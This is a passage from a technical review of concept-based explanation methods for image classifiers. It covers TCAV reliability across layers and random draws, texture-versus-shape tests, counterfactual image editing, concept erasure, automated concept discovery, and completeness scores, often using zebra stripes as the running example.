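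To see how common such disagreement is, Nicolson and colleagues calculate the share p of layers at which a concept scores above random vectors, then take |2(p − 0.5)|. The result is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if four layers split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. Over 6 ImageNet classes and 16 concepts, the average was 0.868, and 14% of the results were 0.5 or lower.

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, tested Broden's stripes on several animals, including zebra, tiger, leopard and lion. They compared the TCAV score at each layer with the score at the last layer before the class scores. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two scores, averaged over the animals. In a ResNet-50 it fell steadily with distance from the output:

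| Layer (latest first) | Difference of means | Fitted boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| layer4.2 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| layer4.1 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| layer4.0 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| layer3.5 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| layer3.4 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

With an average agreement of 0.244, the two scores must lie on opposite sides of 0.5 for more than half of the animals, because scores on the same side differ by at most 0.5 and so have an agreement of at least 0.5. For those animals, analysts using the two layers would disagree about whether stripes count towards the class or against it.

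The fitted-boundary column is consistent with what Nicolson and colleagues saw, with layer4.1 close to the output and the earlier layers further from it. The pattern doesn't hold in DenseNet-121, another common network, where the earliest layer tested agreed almost perfectly with the last one (0.992 with the difference of means) and the layers in between agreed less.

Aslam and colleagues propose using the last layer as a quick substitute for the five before it, which saves computing time. In the ResNet-50, this shortcut would have hidden the disagreement. For ImageNet, they recommend the fitted boundary because its results are more consistent across layers, but consistent results can still be wrong. The lion would make a useful check, since there is no obvious reason for a network to associate stripes with it. However, the published averages combine all the animals, so they don't show whether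 lion scored lower than zebra.

In their ResNet-50 results, scores from the difference of means were more stable from one random draw to the next than scores from the fitted boundary (a standard deviation of 0.047 against 0.134), but less consistent across layers.

### How many random draws are enough

The random draw is the easiest source of variation to control. A curve that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted to their results shows how much their advice to average many modest runs matters. At one layer of a ResNet-50, the variance of a single TCAV score with N random photographs was roughly

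0.0396 / N + 0.00134.

The second term doesn't shrink, however many photographs the analyst adds. An analyst with 300 random photographs can therefore spend them well or badly:

| Use of the photographs | Standard deviation of the result |
| --- | --- |
| One run with 30 | 0.052 |
| One run with 300 | 0.038 |
| Average of ten runs with 30 each | 0.016 |

The last row assumes that no two runs share a photograph. If they do, the scores are not independent and averaging achieves less.

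Wenkmann and Garreau set no fixed number of runs because the best number depends on the software and how the vector is fitted. By a rough estimate from the curve, about 27 runs with 30 photographs each would reduce the standard deviation for this layer to 0.01, and the 500 runs that Kim and colleagues typically used would reduce it to about 0.002. Wenkmann and Garreau found that doubling the number of runs in the Captum library increases the running time by only about half.

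They give different advice to anyone who needs the vector itself, for example to remove a concept from a network. Using more random photographs per run eventually makes the vector more stable. But with photographs and a logistic-regression boundary, its variance rose at first and began to fall only at about 200 random photographs, so going from 50 to 100 may not help.

The striped pictures stay the same in every run. An analyst would have to vary them as well to find out how much the result depends on them, for instance by splitting the set in half and comparing the scores from each half.

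### What else the striped pictures show

The position of the stripes can also affect the vector. Nicolson and colleagues greyed out parts of their striped pictures, leaving stripes only in the middle or only at the edges. The resulting vectors had most of their weight in the corresponding part of the layer. Photographs of fabric that fills the frame could therefore give a different vector for "striped" than photographs of striped objects in the centre, even if the stripes were alike.

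Some of the striped pictures may show zebras, which would be a more serious problem. Nicolson and colleagues, Aslam and colleagues, and Wenkmann and Garreau all took their striped pictures from Broden, and none of them mentions whether the pictures include zebras when describing how they assembled them.

The choice of photographs used to define a concept could greatly affect its TCAV score. For example, a hypothetical network recognises zebras only by their horse shape. Its layer has a stripe feature s and a shape feature h, and the zebra logit is 2h. Every striped picture has s = 1, and one in ten shows a zebra, so their average (s, h) is (1, 0.1). The counterexamples contain neither stripes nor horses, so their average is (0, 0). The difference-of-means vector is (1, 0.1) before scaling, and the gradient is (0, 2). S is therefore 0.2 for every zebra photograph, which gives "striped" a TCAV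 score of 1.0 even though the network does not use stripes to recognise zebras.

In this noise-free example, a single zebra would be enough. In a real network, noise would probably hide the effect of one zebra, but nobody can say in advance how many it would take. The Captum tutorial uses 120 striped pictures, which a person can look through in a few minutes. If any show zebras, the analyst can remove them, fit the vector again and see whether the score for zebra falls.

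## Adding and removing concepts in the image or the network

An analyst can add or remove a concept and see how the classifier's output changes, instead of looking for better concept pictures. This is the most direct test of whether the classifier uses the concept, provided that the analyst can change the concept alone.

### Scraps of zebra on a blank image

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) tested Inception V3, one of the two networks in the original zebra test, on images assembled from concepts. Their program cut photographs into segments, grouped similar segments into concepts and ranked the concepts by TCAV score. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they made 100 images by pasting examples of the four top-ranked concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network labelled more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes,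 including zebra, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Guessing among the 1,000 labels would be right 0.1% of the time.

Random placement destroys the outline of the animal, so zebra skin can be sufficient for the label. But zebra skin is also black and white and has short hair, and its stripes bend and taper. Some segments were large (the coarsest setting cut a photograph into only 15), so a few may have included part of a head or leg. Pasting scraps of striped fabric would show whether stripes are enough without these other features, but Ghorbani and colleagues don't report trying this. The result also doesn't show that stripes are necessary, because the network might recognise a plain white zebra by its shape.

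The same test gave a less favorable result for basketball, where the players' jerseys ranked first, ahead of the ball. Scraps of jersey seemed to be enough for the network to apply the label. The researchers inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. The network had evidently learned to use a concept that often appears with the class.

For the removal test, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new photographs from the same 100 classes and deleted concepts in order of importance. After they deleted the top five, the network mislabelled more than 80% of the photographs it had labelled correctly. When they started with blank images and added the top five, accuracy rose to about 80% of its original level.

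The removal result is weak evidence about stripes. It combines all the classes, and removing five concepts may remove most of a zebra. If only the savanna is left, the network should fail to recognize the animal. A test of stripes would have to change the zebra's coat while keeping the rest of the animal.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, came close to doing that with other animals. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters across an image. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are examples.) They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. In their best-known example, a ResNet-50 labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

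They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories and showed them to people and four networks. The usual score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two sources:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 31.2% for GoogLeNet, the other network in the zebra test. Zebra was not one of the categories, but the result makes it plausible that GoogLeNet would rely more on a zebra's coat than on its outline. A network's preference for texture or shape also depended on its training. A ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings had a shape bias of 81%.

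Putting two cues in conflict shows which has more influence, but the weaker cue may matter too. If a network's zebra logit is 3 for the coat plus 2 for the outline, the coat outweighs the outline in every conflict, yet removing the outline still lowers the logit by two fifths. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore weakened one cue at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, and reduced texture by smoothing away fine detail with a filter that preserves strong edges. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

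| Observer | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this dependence. But by their own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the finer shuffle left only about 18% of the shape, so stronger smoothing might have made texture look more important. Smoothing would also probably leave a zebra's stripes intact, since they have strong edges, so "texture" here excludes the pattern that the zebra test is about.

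The conflict images have problems too. Style transfer spreads the elephant skin over the background as well as the cat. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing it from the background raised shape bias about as much as training on repainted pictures did. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that networks free to choose any ImageNet label named the shape in only 4% of the conflict images, the texture in 21%, and neither in the rest.

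Kim, Lee and colleagues made a new collection of images that show one cue at a time. It has ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. On a 0-to-1 scale, the texture preference of a standard ResNet-50 was 0.77 with the old images and 0.49 with the new ones. The new score avoids unrecognisable mixtures, but it compares shape in classes like clocks with texture in classes like strawberries, so it doesn't show which cue a network would use for an animal that has both.

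Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, defends the original claim with a much simpler experiment. Small networks learned to tell striped squares from dotted circles, so they could use either the shape or the pattern. When Kayyam swapped the patterns, the networks classified the images by pattern. They also did better with the pattern alone than with the shape alone, so the conflict and removal tests agreed. Kayyam attributes this to the design of CNNs, whose filters see only small areas. However, a network without such filters also did better with the pattern alone. This suggests the pictures were partly responsible, since stripes and dots may be easier to learn than the outline of a tiny square. The experiment still shows that a network can come to rely on stripes when the shape would have worked equally well.

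### Newer models on the same tests

Results for newer models are mixed. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on the conflict pictures. In a multiple-choice test, shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%. They could move one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by rewording the prompt, so the cue these models prefer depends partly on the question. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested six versions of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of large vision models, and found a significant preference for shape in all of them.

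A model that prefers shape may still fail to recognise objects from shape alone. In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) tested 26 vision-language models on ordinary pictures and on white silhouettes against black. Gemini 2.5 Flash named 84.6% of the objects in one set of ImageNet photographs but only 17.1% of their silhouettes. Baranwal and colleagues call this drop a "Texture Bias Cliff", but a silhouette lacks colour, background and every contour inside the object as well as texture, and theirs were at most 200 pixels across. The drop also varied greatly between models and image sets. On a collection of thin objects, 16 open models averaged 47.5% with photographs and 46.5% with silhouettes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised cartoon characters equally well either way.

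In autumn 2026, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* reported that standard image classifiers still mostly follow texture in conflict images, and that adding language to their training shifts them towards shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) found a similar shift with another training method. It calls this a change in preference because a conflict test doesn't measure reliance, and that seems the right reading of this whole line of work. A classifier's preference for texture is a reason to suspect that it relies on a zebra's coat, but the coat's effect has to be measured separately.

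### Redrawing an image with the concept switched

To measure that effect, an analyst needs pairs of images that differ only in the concept. Goyal and colleagues could repaint their coloured bars exactly, but nobody can edit a photograph of a zebra that precisely, so they also tried having a neural network draw the pairs. They used a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder draws an image from a code. In their version, the decoder also receives the class and a label for the concept, such as "blonde" or "not blonde".

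They estimated the causal effect in two ways. The first uses only the decoder, which draws two images from the same random code and class, one with the concept and one without. They compared the classifier's outputs for the two images over many codes. The second encodes a real image and has the decoder redraw it with the concept switched, so it can be applied to particular images, such as those the classifier gets wrong.

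The table compares both estimates with the true effect for the bars and for photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. The percentages are how often the concept (red or the object) appeared in each of the two classes.

| Images | Concept in each class | True effect | Decoder alone | Encoder and decoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bars | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Bars | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
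| Bars | 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Rooms | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Rooms | 95%, 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Rooms | 99%, 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The decoder alone came within about 0.06 of the true effect in every case, far closer than TCAV. The version that starts from real images often found only half the effect, and in the third row it found almost none of it. This may be because the code still contains the colour of the original bar, so switching the label only partly changes the bar's colour. For coloured digits, both methods were within 0.005 of the true effect.

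The fourth dataset contained celebrity portraits, which a classifier sorted into men and women. Goyal and colleagues estimated the effect of blonde hair. They had no true value to check against, so they compared their results with those from StarGAN, another image generator. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training set were blonde, their two estimates were 0.59 and 0.51, and StarGAN's was 0.52. The agreement is encouraging, but two generators can make the same mistake if both learned from portraits in which blonde hair often appears with other features.

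Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A generator learns from photographs, so it may add cars when someone asks for bicycles. In the earlier example, the zebra logit is 2s and depends only on stripes. If a generator removes the grass from a zebra photograph and also fades the stripes from 1 to 0.7, the logit falls from 2 to 1.4. The analyst would then report an effect of 0.6 for grass, the error the intervention was supposed to prevent.

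Two checks have been proposed for the image generator. Switching the class should have a large effect, and for the digits the effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. Switching a meaningless label, assigned to images at random, should have no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. However, a generator that fades stripes along with grass could pass both checks, because a random label isn't correlated with anything. Measuring the stripes in the redrawn images would be a more relevant check.

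### Modern image generators

Most recent work uses diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. Their images are far more realistic than those of the 2019 autoencoders, but Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) still describe a trade-off between making the requested change faithfully and preserving the identity of the subject, in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*. A weak edit may leave some of the stripes, while a strong one may turn the zebra into a different animal.

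*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a generator in which users switch named concepts on and off to see which changes would change the prediction. The classifier is part of the generator, so the results explain that classifier rather than one an analyst already has. The system also preserves correlations between features, which helps keep the pictures plausible, but an analyst who wants the effect of grass alone needs to break the correlation between grass and zebras.

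*Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) uses a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to list the concepts in a picture and what each one would affect. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, then makes the edit together with its consequences. Making a face older, for example, may also turn the hair grey. Running a classifier on the edited image shows how its output would change if the person aged, grey hair included. To find out whether the classifier uses wrinkles, the analyst would have to keep the hair as it was. The published examples are faces and weather scenes generated by Stable Diffusion XL, so they don't show how well the method would work for testing classifiers on real photographs.

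### Erasing a concept from the activations

An analyst can also change the network's activations instead of the image. Concept erasure removes a concept's direction from a layer's activations, and the remaining layers compute the output from what is left. The analyst doesn't have to draw the concept, but the result depends on the concept vector.

The earlier stripes-and-grass example shows why. A photograph with both stripes and grass has activations (1, 1), in that order, and a zebra logit of 2. Removing the grass vector, which is (0.8, 1) before scaling, cuts the logit to 0.24. Grass therefore looks almost indispensable, although the network doesn't use it.

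Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) propose a more careful method, Ortho, in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. Ortho sets the value of the erased concept to zero and leaves the values of the other listed concepts unchanged. If stripes are on the list, with the vector (1, 0), the activations become (1, −0.8). The value for grass is then 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8) = 0, and the logit is still 2. If stripes are not on the list, Ortho does not preserve their value, and the logit falls to 0.24 as before.

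They compare Ortho with two existing methods. SPLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors and leaves out the unwanted one. LEACE uses labelled examples to find the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

#### Sets of concepts that keep or change a label

Removing one concept at a time can miss concepts that substitute for each other. For example, a network might label an image "zebra" whenever it detects at least two of stripes, an upright mane and a horse's outline. If all three are present, erasing any one leaves the label unchanged, so each seems irrelevant even though the label depends only on these three concepts.

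Canizales and colleagues therefore search for two kinds of minimal set: one with just enough concepts to keep the label when all the other listed concepts are erased, and one with just enough concepts that erasing them changes the label. In the imaginary network, any two of the three concepts meet both definitions.

The experiments covered CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on two datasets, RIVAL10 (ten classes of animals and objects) and EuroSAT (satellite images of ten types of land). The concept lists had 150 to 300 entries. CLIP produced the concept vectors by encoding captions, so nobody had to collect pictures of each concept, and a linear map translated between CLIP's activations and those of the other networks.

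A list of 300 concepts has about 10⁹⁰ subsets. To make the search feasible, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original label. They report evidence for this, but exceptions are easy to imagine. In a photograph of a zebra beside a car, restoring "stripes" might be enough to produce the label "zebra", but then restoring "car" might change the label.

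The search can find thousands of sets for a single image, but in most cases studied, ten or fewer sets were enough to cover every image. Sets of one or two concepts usually applied to more images than larger sets. Keeping "harbour" was enough for some correctly labelled photographs of ships, as was keeping "forest" for some photographs of deer.

These results don't show that the networks need only "forest" to label an image "deer", because Ortho erases only the listed concepts and leaves everything else in the activations. The simplest version of the search first checks whether this remainder is enough by itself to produce the label, so "forest" must add something, but the remainder may still provide most of the evidence for the label. SPLiCE leaves no remainder, because it rebuilds the activations from concept vectors alone. For VGG-19, however, the rebuilding often changed the label before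 any concept was erased, and Canizales and colleagues had to drop the method for that network.

Some of the most widely applicable sets were odd. For CLIP, "fairy" and "coal" each explained why satellite images received the label for annual crops, and one set for ships was "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Canizales and colleagues treat such cases as signs that a model relies on irrelevant concepts. But a vector made from captions about sausages may also respond to other things, such as long, rounded objects. If so, the concept's name is wrong, and the network may be using relevant features.

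### Side effects of an edit

When an edited image gets a different label, the missing concept may be the reason, or the network may be reacting to the edit itself. Shuffled pictures have hard edges between the pieces, and smoothed ones look blurred. Geirhos and colleagues used conflict images partly because their networks did poorly on silhouettes and line drawings, which look very different from the training photographs. When Kim, Lee and colleagues asked people to name the textures in the conflict images, however, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

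Editing activations can also produce unnatural values. In the example above, Ortho set the grass feature to −0.8, although it is always 0 or 1 in real photographs. The later layers of the toy network don't use the grass feature, so this did not affect the output, but a real network could respond unpredictably to values that never arose in training.

A control edit helps to separate the two explanations. If the logit falls when an analyst blanks out the stripes on a zebra's flank, she can blank out an equal area of grass and see whether it falls as far. She can repaint the coat with the same stripes to test whether repainting alone lowers the logit. If she erases a concept inside the network, she can compare the result with removing a random direction of similar strength. An edit that leaves the logit unchanged is easier to interpret, as long as it really removed the concept.

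None of these controls helps with a concept that nobody thought to edit. A generator needs a label or a prompt, and Canizales and colleagues' search can combine only the concepts on its list. Ghorbani and colleagues let a program choose the segments, but a person still had to look at the ones that worked for zebras and name them "zebra skin".

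## Drawing concepts from the model and measuring what a list omits

Ghorbani and colleagues designed their program to avoid a weakness of TCAV. The number of possible concepts is unlimited, so people may fail to pick the ones that matter and may never notice. An analyst who expects a network to use stripes tests stripes, gets a high score and has no reason to test the mane. She could instead extract candidate concepts from the network's own activations, or keep her list and measure how much of the network's behaviour it doesn't explain.

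### Cutting concepts out of photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues call their method ACE, for automated concept-based explanation. It needs a trained classifier and photographs of one class (they used 50), but no concept labels.

1. A standard image-processing program cuts each photograph into segments three times, first into 15, then into 50 and then into 80. The large segments tend to show objects and the small ones textures. Fifty photographs give 7,250 segments.
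2. ACE resizes each segment to fit the network's input, fills the empty space with grey and records the activations at a late layer.
3. A clustering algorithm called k-means sorts the segments into 25 groups. It starts with 25 provisional centres, assigns each segment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats.
4. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest to each centre and drops the rest as outliers. It also drops groups that are very small or come from only a few photographs, such as one unusual patch of grass.
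5. Each remaining group serves as a set of concept pictures, and TCAV gives it a score.

At most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments survive the fourth step.

ACE groups segments by the network's activations, so the groups need not match human categories. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network treats them differently or the clustering split one concept into three. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo mattered and the asphalt didn't. The players' jerseys that ranked first for basketball best show the method's value, because an analyst drawing up a list would probably have started with the ball, the hoop and the court.

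ACE still relies on TCAV to score the groups, so a group of jerseys can get a high score because of the arms and gym floors in the same segments. It also finds only concepts that consist of groups of pixels, so it could find a zebra's leg but not the number of legs.

Thirty people tested whether the groups made sense by picking the odd one out of six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Both figures are close to the maximum, so they show that the groups are coherent but not that they are better than hand-labelled ones.

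The participants also compared four segments from one group with four random segments from the same class, and picked the group as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described the group in one word, and on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Ghorbani and colleagues see this as evidence that the groups have consistent meanings. But the disagreement matters to an analyst who has to report a finding, because "the network uses faces" and "the network uses people" are different claims.

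### Discovery methods since ACE

K-means puts every segment in exactly one group, which is awkward for a piece of photograph that shows both stripes and grass. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows mixtures. It stacks the activations of all the pieces into a table A, one row per piece, and looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers such that

A ≈ S Cᵀ.

Each column of C is a concept's direction in the activations, and each row of S lists how much of every concept one piece contains, for example 0.7 of one and 0.4 of another.

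In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) apply this to photographs of ambulances and recreational vehicles and to images of skin lesions. They try every number of concepts from 6 to 16 and keep the number that gives the highest score on a measure they designed. The score is higher when a concept's strongest examples come mostly from one class. A grass concept shared by zebras and antelopes would tend to lower it, even if the network used grass to recognise both.

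They also compared three ways of extracting concepts. Matrix factorisation rebuilt a ResNet-50's activations on vehicle photographs with an error of 0.40, compared with 0.50 for k-means, but the k-means concepts were more stable, with an instability of 0.01 against 0.09. Principal component analysis, which allows negative amounts, had the smallest error (0.38) and by far the least stable concepts (0.28). The concepts feed into a new classifier, so the importance scores describe that classifier and not the ResNet-50.

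Sparse autoencoders can extract far more concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy a layer's activations a by way of a hidden layer h, which is often wider. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|hⱼ|,

where â is the copy. The second term penalises activity in the hidden layer, so only a few hidden units respond to any one image. Each unit is a candidate concept.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extracted 2,648 concepts from an ImageNet classifier this way. To name each unit, GPT-4.1 compared ten images that strongly activated it with ten that didn't. GPT-4.1 gave some units in a skin-lesion classifier names related to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that it over-interpreted the highlighting they had added to show where each unit responded.

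They call a name "only a hypothesis" about what a unit does, so they had GPT-4.1 check for each named concept in up to 1,000 images and trained a new concept layer on its answers. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for ImageNet. The new layer follows the names more closely than the hidden units would, but it is not part of the original network.

All three methods leave important choices to people:

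| Choice | ACE | Matrix factorisation | Sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What to analyse | Segments at three scales | Patches of a fixed size | Whole images |
| How many concepts | 25 groups, then filtering | 6 to 16, by a designed score | At most four units per activation, then pruning |
| Where names come from | People looking at the segments | Descriptions added for display | GPT-4.1 |

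The budget limited each activation to four units, since every extra concept needs labelled images. GPT-4.1 saves people from having to name each concept, but it uses the same vocabulary the analyst would have used.

### Scoring a list for completeness

Since TCAV scores can't reveal that a list is too short, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a score for the list as a whole:

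completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance).

To find how accurately the network can classify images from the concepts alone, the analyst scores how closely the activations for each part of an image match each concept vector, and sets weak matches to zero. She trains a small network to rebuild the activations from only these scores, then feeds the result into the original network's remaining layers. One network that Yeh and colleagues studied recognised 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 2%. If a list of concepts gave 68% accuracy, its completeness would be (0.68 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.75.

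Listed concepts can be important even when their completeness score is low. Yeh and colleagues imagine a network that answers "yes" when an odd number of features is present. With ten features, someone who knows whether each of nine is present can still only guess the answer, so the completeness of those nine is 0. Adding the tenth raises it to 1, although all ten matter equally. TCAV could easily miss all ten, because adding a feature raises the output for half of the images and lowers it for the other half.

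Yeh and colleagues also search for concept vectors that maximise completeness. They tested this on drawings with up to 15 shapes, 5 of which determined the labels. People recognised all five of those shapes in the results, compared with three in ACE's results. On animal photographs, the search found a concept nobody had suggested, a grass texture that counted towards squirrel, rabbit and bobcat. However, the grass may just appear alongside these animals in the photographs, as in the earlier examples.

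A later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), advises users to label more concepts if the score is too low.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove a related result for any method that rebuilds activations from concepts, including k-means, matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders. If the typical error in the rebuilt activations is R, and the later layers can magnify a change by a factor of at most L, then

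typical error in the output ≤ L × R.

A list that rebuilds the activations well must therefore recover the output well. In a ResNet-50, the actual output error was only about a quarter of this limit at one point in the network and a tenth at another, mainly because most of the rebuilding errors hardly affected the output. Kůr and colleagues compare predictions made from the concepts with the network's own output, whereas the 2019 score compares them with the true labels. The network's output is the better target for explaining its mistakes.

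They add that their guarantees don't show whether the concepts mean anything to people. Fifty directions can rebuild a layer's activations even if none matches something a person would recognise.

### What stripes, dots and zigzags leave out

A small example shows how large the gap can be when TCAV works perfectly. Suppose a network computes the zebra logit as

2s + 4h + 2m,

where s, h and m are each 1 or 0 for stripes, a horse's shape and an upright mane. Each feature is present in half of the test pictures, independently of the others. Dots and zigzags have no effect. With clean concept vectors, stripes score 1.0, and an analyst who has tested only the three textures might well stop there.

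A feature that is present half the time has a variance of 0.25, and it contributes 0.25 times its squared weight to the logit's variance. The contributions are 1 for stripes, 4 for shape and 1 for the mane, or 6 in total.

| Concepts on the list | Explained | Unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stripes, dots, zigzags | 17% | 83% |
| The same and mane | 33% | 67% |
| The same three and horse shape | 83% | 17% |
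| All five | 100% | 0% |

The labels are no easier to predict. If the network answers "zebra" whenever the logit is above 5, an analyst who knows only the textures can predict its answer for 62.5% of the pictures, the same share she would get right by always saying "not zebra".

The unexplained share also depends on the pictures. If stripes and horse shape have a correlation of 0.8, as they might in a collection with many zebras, the three textures explain 73% of the variance instead of 17%. This is because stripes now also predict the horse's shape, though neither the network nor the effect of stripes has changed. A small unexplained share is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete unless the pictures separate its concepts from everything that usually accompanies them.

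### Attributes first, then a remainder

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, measured this kind of gap in a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. They used 112 objects and parts that people had labelled in ADE20k. ELUDE first looks for a weighted sum of these attributes that reproduces the label the network chose, with a penalty that removes attributes of little use. It then keeps those weights and adds a few unlabelled features, computed from the activations, to account for what is left:

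class score = weighted attributes + weighted unlabelled features.

The order matters because if ELUDE fitted both parts together, the unlabelled features could copy the network's last layer and leave nothing for the attributes to explain. But fitting the attributes first also gives them credit for anything they predict through correlation, just as the stripes got credit for the horse's shape.

For the choice between indoor and outdoor, six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) reproduced 95.7% of the network's answers. The upper limit was 97.7%, the share that a linear layer with access to all the activations could reproduce on the same pictures. With 16 kinds of scene, the attributes reproduced only 46.2% of the answers, against an upper limit of 78.0%. The share varied widely by kind of scene, from 99.0% of the network's "home/hotel" answers to none for seven of the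 16 kinds, including indoor sports and industrial sites.

Adding eight unlabelled features raised the total to over 75%. When Ramaswamy and colleagues used four instead, the pictures that most strongly activated one of them showed castle-like buildings, which could become the next attribute to label. They worry that other researchers might cite a small number of unlabelled features to claim that their own list is good enough, but here eight such features closed nearly all of a gap of more than 30 percentage points.

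They also applied ELUDE to a concept bottleneck model for birds, which predicts the species from 112 named attributes alone. The attributes that people had marked in the pictures reproduced only 29.4% of its predictions, hardly more than the 26.6% for an ordinary network. The model passes on a graded value for each attribute instead of a yes or no, and these values can carry information about the species that is unrelated to the named attribute, an effect researchers call leakage.

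### Random concepts that predict well

Leakage also means that a list can predict a network's answers almost perfectly and still explain nothing. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the zebra logit is 2a₁. Someone defines two meaningless concepts, "trumpet" = a₁ + a₂ and "mortgage" = a₁ − 2a₂. Then

2a₁ = (4 × trumpet + 2 × mortgage) / 3,

so the two concepts recover the logit exactly.

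Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version of this. They take a linear classifier with weights w on d activations and replace the activations with k random directions. With the best possible final layer, the average squared error is at most

λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²,

where λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The limit falls steadily as k grows and is zero once k reaches d. For a ResNet-18, whose last layer before the class scores has 512 activations, 512 random concepts would be enough. This is the mathematics behind the concept models that did well with Roman law terms.

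Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models that use the same small number of concepts per class. The table shows each model's accuracy with an average of five concepts per class. The random layer has untrained weights, and the 2023 model uses the GPT-3 lists described earlier. VLG-CBM uses an object detector to check which concepts appear in each image.

| Images | Random layer | 2023 model | VLG-CBM |
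| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Limiting the number of concepts helps on the first two collections, where meaningful lists clearly beat random directions. On the birds, the random layer beat the 2023 model by 15 percentage points. A limit of five per class still lets each of the 200 species use whichever of the 512 random directions happen to suit it.

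De Santis and colleagues found a different problem in VLG-CBM's own results. When they replaced its bird concepts with random words, the model still came close to the original network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction. VLG-CBM looks for a concept only in images of the classes it was written for. If the detector searches for "trumpet" only in pictures of cardinals, every picture marked "trumpet" shows a cardinal, and the model learns to use "trumpet" as a label for cardinals. When they searched all the images for every concept, accuracy dropped sharply for both real concepts and random words.

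With three to five concepts per prediction, their own model did better than random words, but the advantage largely disappeared at ten or more. So before taking a high completeness score as support for a list, an analyst should compute the score for the same number of random vectors. If the random vectors score about as high, the result doesn't support the named concepts.

Long lists are also a problem for readers, who usually see only the top few concepts. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each species in three earlier bird classifiers. This changed 49%, 81% and 98% of the models' decisions, so showing only the top five concepts would have left out much of what determined the answer.

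### Whether existing words are enough

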